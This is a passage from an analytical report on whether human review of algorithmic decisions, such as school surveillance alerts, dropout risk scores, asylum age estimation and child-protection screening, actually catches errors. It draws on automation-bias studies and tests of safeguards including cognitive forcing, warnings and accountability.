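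The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, because journalists obtained the district's records. Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Officials did not defer to every alert, although the records can't show whether they dismissed the right ones. Pupils can still suffer from an alert that staff later dismiss. Gaggle's software flagged the work of one photography class for suspected nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office.

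Alerts can also be so common that they reveal little about any one child. In a district in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10% of enrolment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, they flagged about one in four. A counsellor at Skyview High School saw some benefit even in false alarms because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know.

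Newer systems also monitor what pupils ask chatbots. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reports that Securly marked 2% of nearly 1.2 million such exchanges as potentially unsafe, or more than 24,000 in under three months. If these were spread evenly over the 1,300 districts involved, each would have about 18, few enough for someone to follow up properly. Some were plainly serious, including one in which a pupil asked for help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts.

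Schools and companies say that this monitoring saves lives. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 between 2018 and 2023. The digital rights group EFF criticises this figure because the company designed the measure itself. To count a life as saved, Gaggle would have to know that the pupil would have died without the alert. Some claims by individual schools may well be true, since a teacher would otherwise never see a midnight message about suicide. But critics cited in IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?* point out that there is little independent research. Omission errors are even harder to count, because a pupil who confides in a friend on her own phone leaves nothing for the school to find.

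### Wisconsin's dropout scores

For about a decade, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated how likely pupils in the middle grades are to finish high school on time. It uses records such as test scores, attendance and discipline to label each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Nobody has to approve a label before a school sees it. The only check is the judgment of the teachers and principals who read it, and the state lets them decide how to respond.

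The Markup reported in 2023 that when Wisconsin's dropout warning system predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. False alarms were much more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Some predictions might have proved wrong because schools helped the flagged pupils and kept them from dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the system had made such a difference, using nearly ten years of data. The scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

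They also argue that the state could direct help just as well using only information about pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individuals. Dropping out is so concentrated in certain places that a child's school reveals much of what the score does. Helping whole schools would also avoid labelling individual pupils.

The study measured graduation, not how teachers used the labels, so it can't show whether teachers ignored the labels or acted on them with little success. A teacher might also defer to a label without doing anything a researcher could count. If she sees "high risk" beside a 12-year-old's name and quietly expects less of him, there is no decision for anyone to review or for his parents to contest.

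What happens when nobody checks a dropout score or a weapon alert seems to matter more than how much time there is to check it. If a school ignores a dropout label, the pupil's life goes on as before, so the tool may achieve nothing. But once someone has reported a gun, police will come unless another person stops them. A school has years to check a dropout score, while the police in Baltimore County reached Kenwood 19 minutes after the alert. Even so, time doesn't explain much of what went wrong, because the safety staff at Kenwood needed only two minutes to reach the right answer, and the principal made her report 11 minutes after that. Extra time would therefore do little for a dropout system unless someone has the job of responding to it, and a weapon alert needs a reliable way to stop the response.

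### Estimating an asylum seeker's age

If British border officers cannot decide whether someone is an adult, they must treat that person as a child. The Home Office was still testing its facial age estimation software in late 2026. *UK to use AI to flag adult migrants allegedly posing as children* (Solmaz, 2026) reports plans for a trial on live cases in Dover in 2027 and a wider rollout in the middle of that year. The software could give officers an estimated age or only a yes-or-no answer about whether someone is above a set age.

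Officers can treat a young person without documents as an adult only if two of them independently judge that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that he is "significantly over 18". If they have doubts, he goes to a local authority, where social workers may carry out a fuller assessment. Social workers at the border can give their views earlier, and officers must take these into account. But the Home Office's guide has no rule for when a social worker thinks a boy is 16 and the software estimates 21. If the officers accept the software's estimate, he could miss the fuller assessment that would have shown it was wrong.

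A child whom officers treat as an adult may be detained or have to share a bedroom with adult strangers. Jha explains that the child cannot appeal this first decision and can challenge it only through judicial review. If officers instead treat an adult as a child, the adult may end up in a children's home or a school.

Officers already make many mistakes without software. They judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Later assessments found that 326 of them (17%) were children, and another 377 cases were still pending. If everyone in the pending cases were found to be a child, the share would be 37%. Jha cites an inspection of earlier decisions in which local authorities had reassessed 29 people judged to be adults and found that 22 were children. That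 rate is much higher, probably because people who looked young were more likely to get a second assessment.

The argument for using software to estimate age is that its errors might be smaller and are easier to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software on large sets of photographs. In its November 2026 results, the best system was off by an average of 1.45 years for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. However, those tests used visa photographs, and the Home Office still puts the error at around 2.5 years for people near 18.

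An error of that size matters a great deal for people close to 18. The table shows what would happen to people who have just turned 17 or 20 if the software counted everyone above a certain estimated age as an adult. It assumes that estimates miss by 2.5 years on average and that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age.

| Cut-off | 17-year-olds counted as adults | 20-year-olds counted as children |
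|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 26% |
| 21 | 10% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 94% |

A higher cut-off protects nearly all the children, but only by letting most of the young adults through. Choosing a cut-off therefore means deciding which error is worse. Better software can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

Real errors are also less evenly spread than in this example. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025. In it, even the best product estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years. More people from that region had their age questioned in 2025 than from any other.

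The journalists also analysed NIST's data on software from Cognitec, whose algorithm the Home Office has chosen. The software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults on photographs from the US border, and more than a third on better photographs. In its own evaluation, the Home Office noted that pictures taken when people first arrive are "routinely worse" than later ones. Raising the cut-off age would reduce the errors but make them more unequal. A West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classed as an adult with a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a cut-off of 24.

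These figures measure different things, so they don't prove that the software is worse than the officers. The 17% is the share of supposed adults who turned out to be children, while the two-thirds is the share of 16-year-olds whom the software took for adults. A fair test would have officers and software judge the same people. Biometric Update's *Ingenium begins two-year UK gov't contract for biometric testing and assurance* reports that the Home Office has commissioned outside testing, including a £3 million contract for its biometric systems that began in September 2026. Such tests would also need to measure what officers decide after seeing an estimate, because the software's accuracy figures alone can't show how much officers defer to it.

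The border security minister, Alex Norris, says in LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers* that adults making false claims divert support from children at risk. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan to use AI face scanning to check asylum seekers' ages. A coalition of refugee and children's organisations argues more narrowly that AI should never be the deciding factor in determining someone's age, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*.

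The Home Office replies that the software will not overrule human judgement and will give officers more confidence. But the present rule protects children by making officers act on their doubts. An officer who thinks a boy is "maybe 19, maybe younger" must treat him as a child. If the software then estimates 22, she may feel sure enough to call him an adult, even though she has learned nothing new about his life. An estimate of 16 could equally raise a doubt that stops an officer from wrongly treating a child as an adult, so the software would be much safer if officers could use it only as a reason to treat someone as a child.

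Officers may also give too much weight to an estimate that matches their own. Exhaustion and trauma can make a teenager look older, and the Home Office's evaluation noted that this seemed to affect the software too. If an officer and the software both put a boy's age at 20, both may be wrong for the same reason. A social worker can look for evidence that doesn't depend on his appearance by asking what year he started school and how old his sister was when he left.

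## What does mandatory human review achieve?

The Home Office, Allegheny County and New York's child welfare agency all rely on mandatory human review, a rule that a person must examine the machine's output before it takes effect. Reviewers can correct wrong recommendations, but they can also introduce errors by changing right ones.

For a yes-or-no decision, the result depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right recommendations that she reverses. Then

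final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The errors that remain after review are the tool's errors that the reviewer lets through plus the errors she adds. Suppose a tool is wrong on 10 of every 100 referrals, and the reviewer reverses 30% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. She corrects three of the 10 errors, leaving seven, and adds 4.5 by reversing some of the 90 right recommendations. Review raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%, even though she is six times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one.

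Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she adds. If a tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and she corrects a share d of its errors but wrongly changes a share f of its correct outputs, then review reduces errors only when ed > (1 − e)f, or d ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e. When the two sides are equal, the number of errors stays the same.

| Machine's error rate | Ratio of d to f needed to break even | Wrong advice she must reverse if she also reverses 5% of right advice |
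|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 45% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 1% | 99 | Impossible |

The more accurate a tool is, the more likely it is that a reviewer who overrides it will be replacing a correct recommendation. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who reverses 5% of its correct recommendations adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every mistake the tool makes. An agency that buys a more accurate tool therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or who intervenes less often.

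This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which few child protection agencies would accept. Suppose that missing a child in serious danger is ten times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, and that the reviewer sees only referrals the tool would close. The reviewer then needs a ratio only a tenth as high. If 10% of those closures are wrong, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.9, and even reopening cases at random would do slightly more good than harm. If about one closure in 90 is wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 children, the required ratio is about 9. An agency has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can judge whether its review works.

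### Can reviewers tell good advice from bad?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

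One set of experiments in the review shows the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so adding people to the AI raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63%) in every 100 pictures.

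Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, review works worst where the tool outperforms staff, which is also where agencies have the best reason to buy it.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer results look similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The first figure comes from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, but only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, which the second figure requires. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't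 show that dividing the work was the cause.

Many agencies would never let an algorithm decide by itself, so whether staff decide better with the tool than without it matters more to them than whether they do better than the tool alone. The Colorado simulation could not settle whether the algorithm alone would have done better than teams who saw its scores. An improvement over staff working without the tool is a reason to use it, but does not prove that staff catch its errors.

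In a European Commission study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. They recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

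The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against women.

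The researchers had told the professionals about the discrimination, so their decisions can't be explained simply by a failure to notice it. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic AI was the more accurate predictor in the researchers' own checks. In later interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Reviewers can therefore recognise a problem and still have little reason to act on it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reasonably concludes from these results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

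*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes University of Washington research in which people followed biased advice much more readily, up to 90% of the time. Because results differ this much, an agency can't take its values of d and f from someone else's experiment.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether the design of a review task changes how well people do it. They asked 2,784 people, recruited online, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

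Half the participants only had to mark any AI figure they thought was wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, which is the result Beck and colleagues emphasise. But that group also rejected fewer right figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though accuracy did not differ after statistical adjustment. The extra work made people less willing to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

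The other two changes made no clear difference. Some participants saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but both groups checked the rest about equally well. That seems to conflict with the idea that a good record makes people less watchful, although three figures are a very short record. A bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either. Attitudes to AI mattered more, as participants who were sceptical of it missed fewer errors than those who liked it.

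People also caught some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. In one table, the AI's figure was right but the rule behind it was obscure, and 79% of people wrongly rejected the figure.

If people caught roughly two-thirds of the errors, as these rates suggest, their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about a third of the correct figures. Reviewing this way would improve the results of a tool that was wrong more than a third of the time, as this one was, with errors in four tables out of seven. It would make a tool that was wrong 10% of the time less accurate, because about a third of its correct answers would become errors. People might reject fewer figures if errors were rare, but the study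 did not test this. It also had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot separate mistakes caused by deferring to the AI from those caused by the difficulty of the tables.

The most relevant test for young people comes from schools. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The teachers could revise the mark, and the researchers measured how unfair it remained. When the original mark was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% greater if the mark was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the original mark was too generous, the label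 made no significant difference.

This is evidence that professionals sometimes defer more to a machine than to a colleague, which the Dutch experiments on teachers' performance did not find. The effect applies only to harsh marks, and 22% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many marks the teachers left badly wrong. But the pupils affected are those who most needed the teacher to step in.

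Skitka used the same flight simulator to test two ways of strengthening a review rule. She had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and others that they had to. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

None of this had a significant effect on errors. Across all the crews, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31 wrong instructions, and those told that they could check followed 3.84, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, who were told to check and also taught about automation bias, followed only 2.59 but missed just as many unannounced events. The order to check, which is similar to a mandatory review rule, achieved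 little by itself.

### Four ways to write a review rule

Many agencies require approval only when someone wants to depart from the machine's recommendation. If Leah's screener thinks a label recommending an investigation is probably wrong, she can still agree with one click, whereas disagreeing brings the extra work and scrutiny that Allegheny's workers described. If the investigation turns out to be pointless, nobody will ask why she agreed. She may therefore disagree only when she is very sure the label is wrong, even if it is also wrong in many of the cases where she is only fairly sure.

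There is nonetheless a statistical case for this rule. Suppose the tool is again wrong 10% of the time, and two reviewers independently each reverse 30% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones.

| Rule | Wrong advice reversed | Right advice reversed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Two reviewers, either can reverse | 51% | 9.75% | 13.7% |
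| Two reviewers, both must agree to reverse | 9% | 0.25% | 9.3% |

Requiring the screener and supervisor to agree on an override prevents nearly all the mistaken reversals, so two mediocre reviewers can improve slightly on the tool. But 91% of the tool's errors still get through. The benefit also depends on the supervisor forming her own view. If she approves every override the screener requests, only one person is reviewing the tool, and if the screener stops requesting them, nobody is. Allegheny's supervisors overrode the label in a substantial share of cases, so requiring their approval need not end disagreement with the tool. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists supervisor approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

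An agency can remove the imbalance by requiring the same work whichever way the screener decides. For example, it could require her to name the fact in the file that best supports her decision, whether or not she agrees with the tool. At three minutes a referral, this would take five hours per 100 referrals. Screeners could also fall into using stock phrases such as "score consistent with history", so a manager would have to read a sample. None of the studies described here tested such a rule. Beck and colleagues propose another way to equalise the work, in which one person only judges whether the output is right and someone else corrects it.

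Checking everything carefully may be unrealistic. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. Their feelings don't show which method catches more errors, but people are unlikely to follow a rule carefully for long if they find it pointless.

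A second independent reader judges the case from the original records, without seeing the tool's output or the first person's decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person can review the case. Skitka's pairs were not independent in this way, because both students watched the same screen and received the same wrong instructions. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A manager who signs off an AI-written assessment is in much the same position if she reads the draft without meeting the family. Independent review roughly doubles the work, so an agency might keep it for removals and other decisions that are hard to undo. Both readers can still miss something that the file leaves out.

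The last option is to review a decision only when somebody appeals. One advantage is that contested decisions are more likely to be wrong. If 10% of all decisions are wrong but 40% of contested ones are, the ratio a reviewer needs to break even falls from 9 to 1.5. An appeal can also bring in facts that nobody had before.

People appeal only against errors that hurt them. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, students could ask for a person to regrade their answers, and none of the requests was to correct a mark that was too high. This is tolerable in marking, where appeals might even correct some of the harsh AI marks that teachers leave unchanged. In child protection, there may be no one to appeal when a referral is wrongly closed. Green adds that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge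 or money to appeal.

### Who takes the blame?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, they all assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence indicates people can't do so reliably.

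Green argues that the assumption is itself harmful. It makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt, because agencies can answer any worry about errors or prejudice by saying that a person makes the final decision. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool so unreliable that staff must often overrule it, but the review rule lets the agency postpone that choice.

Mandatory human review also shifts blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, citing "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system. Leah's agency could likewise praise its tool's accuracy when buying it, then stress the screener's discretion if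 a child with a low score comes to harm. Leah's name is on the decision, although her director chose the tool, set her caseload and decided what the screen would show.

Some of Green's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He treats many of judges' departures from risk scores as harmful, and the unequal treatment of Black defendants supports him. But a judge who is lenient towards a 20-year-old has not made an error just by ignoring a prediction. Green also acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners made up for many wrong scores. His point about blame doesn't depend on how well people review, because even an excellent screener should not have to answer for a director's decision to buy a bad tool.

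Green opposes letting algorithms decide without human review. He proposes that an agency first justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the tool improves decisions and that the planned form of review works. The public would then have to approve the tool before the agency could use it. A small council would struggle to produce such evidence alone, though several could share a study if they used the same tool in the same way.

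### What review can still do

Reviewers are most useful for catching obvious errors, such as a score based on the wrong child's record. They can spot these without knowing how the tool works, which is consistent with the high detection rates for misspelt figures in *Bias in the Loop*. Such errors may be rare, but they can affect many families at once, and one worker who notices an error can lead an agency to find a problem in its software.

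A reviewer can also bring in facts that the tool lacks, as when the Allegheny screener knew that a child's father was in jail. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) similarly argues that bank staff's judgement is indispensable when circumstances are too complex for a scoring model. This suggests allowing overrides only when a worker can point to a fact the tool lacked or something it got wrong. Such a rule should reduce mistaken reversals while keeping useful ones, although none of the experiments tested it. It would also exclude some good overrides, because an experienced worker may sense that something is wrong before she can say what.

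Human review also gives families someone who can answer them. Leah's mother can ask a social worker what the concern is, correct a mistake about her boyfriend, and expect a reply, none of which she can do with a score. This has value even if it never changes the error rate, but it does little good if the worker doesn't know what the tool contributed or can't change the result.

Faas and colleagues draw on earlier research showing that effective reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can weaken, for example) and the motivation to review properly. At Kenwood High School, the safety staff knew enough to reject the weapon alert, and their review would have satisfied a policy requiring a human to check every alert, but their cancellation did not stop the police.

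### What an agency would have to measure

An agency needs to estimate e, d and f separately for recommendations to act and recommendations to do nothing. It can't work them out from how often staff override the tool. The reviewer in the first example overrides 7.5 recommendations in every 100, and 4.5 of those overrides are mistakes. Another reviewer could override the same number, correct an error every time, and cut the error rate to 2.5%.

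Targets for override rates can make decisions worse. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that a decision is really automated. A manager who responds by demanding more overrides will push staff to reverse correct recommendations, especially if the tool is good. Allegheny's meetings about overrides of the mandatory label instead pushed staff towards fewer overrides. The manager would not know in either case which overrides were right.

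A better method is to take a random sample of decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the tool, and have experienced staff judge them again from the original records without seeing the tool's output or the earlier decision. The sample has to be fairly large. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 400 cases will contain about 40 errors. If reviewers caught 12 of those, the estimate of d would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 44%.

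To test whether reviewers catch gross errors, the agency can plant some, such as a missing referral or a sibling's record, in practice cases. This costs less and endangers no family, though staff may look harder when they suspect a test. The agency can also check computer logs to see whether a reviewer opened the file before agreeing. This would identify reviewers who don't look at the evidence, but not those who look and defer anyway.

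Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal article, gives the example of fairness in hiring, where a developer's statistical measure may differ from what discrimination law requires. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to show that a tool unduly influenced a reviewer. Child protection has the same difficulty, because two good social workers can disagree about whether a cold house and a tired mother justify a visit. The agency can at least measure how often its experienced staff disagree when they decide without the tool. If they split evenly on a case, a reviewer who sided with the tool has not clearly made an error.

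The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. An agency that audits its reviews could give each reviewer their results, with details of the cases they got wrong.

Even good values of d and f would not prove that children are safer. To test that, a trial could randomly assign referrals to two different review rules and compare later hospital visits, as Grimon and Mills did for referrals with and without scores. Their trial could barely detect an effect, and changing the review rule probably has a smaller effect than providing a score, so several agencies would need to run the trial together.

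## Which other safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Requiring people to review a machine's output achieves little by itself, so researchers have tried changing what reviewers see, when they see it and what happens afterwards. A good safeguard helps people catch more of the tool's errors without making them reject more of its correct advice. Very few of their tests involved decisions about children.

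### Deciding before seeing the advice

If Leah's screener has to record a decision before the score appears, the score can't anchor the first reading of the file. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, a procedure that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think as they decide. Other versions make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three versions on 199 online workers. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each pictured meal and replace it. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making a first choice, after waiting 30 seconds, or on request.

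| | Advice shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but it barely changed their overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people who got right advice chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, so forcing probably also made them reject some good advice. The three versions of forcing worked about equally well. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. Designs tended to protect people less when people liked and trusted them more.

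Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, a task much closer to child protection than choosing ingredients is. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people used a chatbot designed to steer their choices. They went along with it 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the right moment. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they went along with it 63.0% of the time, so the extra work brought no clear benefit.

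The test closest to young people's services was a randomised trial that did not involve AI, described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. Mental health professionals learned about common thinking errors and how to counter them, and then made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. But in another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

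Some of Allegheny's screeners already guessed the score before running the tool, but nobody has tested whether this helps. Recording a first decision before seeing the score would take a minute or two per referral, and staff might resent it. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate an extra step like this better than consumers do. These records would also help an agency measure over-reliance among its own staff.

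### Warnings about a particular case

A screener can't know from a general reminder to be careful which of 100 scores to doubt. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a signal for each case. Their participants, 72 doctors with AI training, worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 available. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group of doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three LLMs of different families.

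Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the benefit came from the three faulty recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. This is promising, given that AI training alone had not protected the doctors in the earlier trial. But the interval is wide, and the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure caused the improvement.

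The doctors may also have simply obeyed the traffic light. That would be automation bias towards a second machine, and would do no harm as long as the second machine was right. Other LLMs may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted, but they could make the same real error as the first if they learned from similar text. The light would then be green when it should be red.

None of the studies described here tried such signals in children's services. They might suit AI-written case records, because other models could compare each sentence of a draft with the transcript and mark any that the transcript doesn't support. The extra computing would probably cost far less than a social worker's time. For risk scores, a check for missing data might be more useful. In Allegheny, a notice such as "this score counts no earlier referrals, but the family's file shows four" would have exposed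 the fault that went unnoticed for more than two years.

### Explanations and the form of the output

Explanations made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, as Vicente and Matute (2026) note in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, although an explanation should help a reviewer reject advice that rests on a bad reason. Explanations can even increase over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles people assign to LLMs, cites a study in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of an LLM's answers.

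Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and full explanations protected them from wrong suggestions better than partial ones did. This fits the pattern, since a reader can check a spelling correction at a glance.

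A risk score is harder to explain usefully. An explanation such as "High risk because of family history" gives Leah's screener nothing to check. If the tool instead shows "One earlier referral, from a neighbour, four years ago", with a link to the report, she can see in a minute whether it has the right family and whether the old report matters now.

A related possible safeguard is to show people less summarised data. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave people a dashboard with AI recommendations for selecting job applicants. People who saw highly summarised data spent less time on the page that displayed it. Participants who checked more thoroughly tended to choose more suitable applicants, but careful people may do both, so this doesn't prove that more detail improves decisions.

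The wording of the output can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Recommendations from a biased system led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but descriptive flags from the same kind of system did not. An agency could apply this at almost no cost by replacing a recommendation such as "screen in" with a description of what the tool found, but staff might then also take less notice of good advice.

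### Telling people that the tool makes mistakes

A warning about errors is perhaps the easiest safeguard to add. Vicente and Matute tested several such warnings in three experiments. People imagined they were doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples by colour, with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample.

In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those samples. Students who read that 80% were correct made errors on 20%, and those who read neither statement made errors on 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The warning did not reduce accuracy on the other samples. In the second experiment, a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered errors from about 30% to 17%.

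The third experiment repeated the second and added people who worked without AI. This time, the warned group made errors on 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong and the unwarned group on 35%, not a clear difference. People without AI made errors on only 4%.

Warnings may sometimes help a little. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more when they were given information about system errors, but Vicente and Matute list that study among those where warnings did not reliably improve decisions.

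Professionals may respond differently from students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Experiments on non-experts may therefore overstate how much professionals rely on AI, and so how much a warning could help them.

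### Accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions might make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

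Kupfer and colleagues also found that telling people they were responsible for a decision did not make them check more. An agency therefore can't expect much from an on-screen reminder such as "you remain accountable".

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A screener who has to explain why she agreed with a score could sincerely cite a pattern of neglect that isn't in the file. Asking her to link to the entry she relied on would be safer than asking her to describe it.

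### Planted errors and audits

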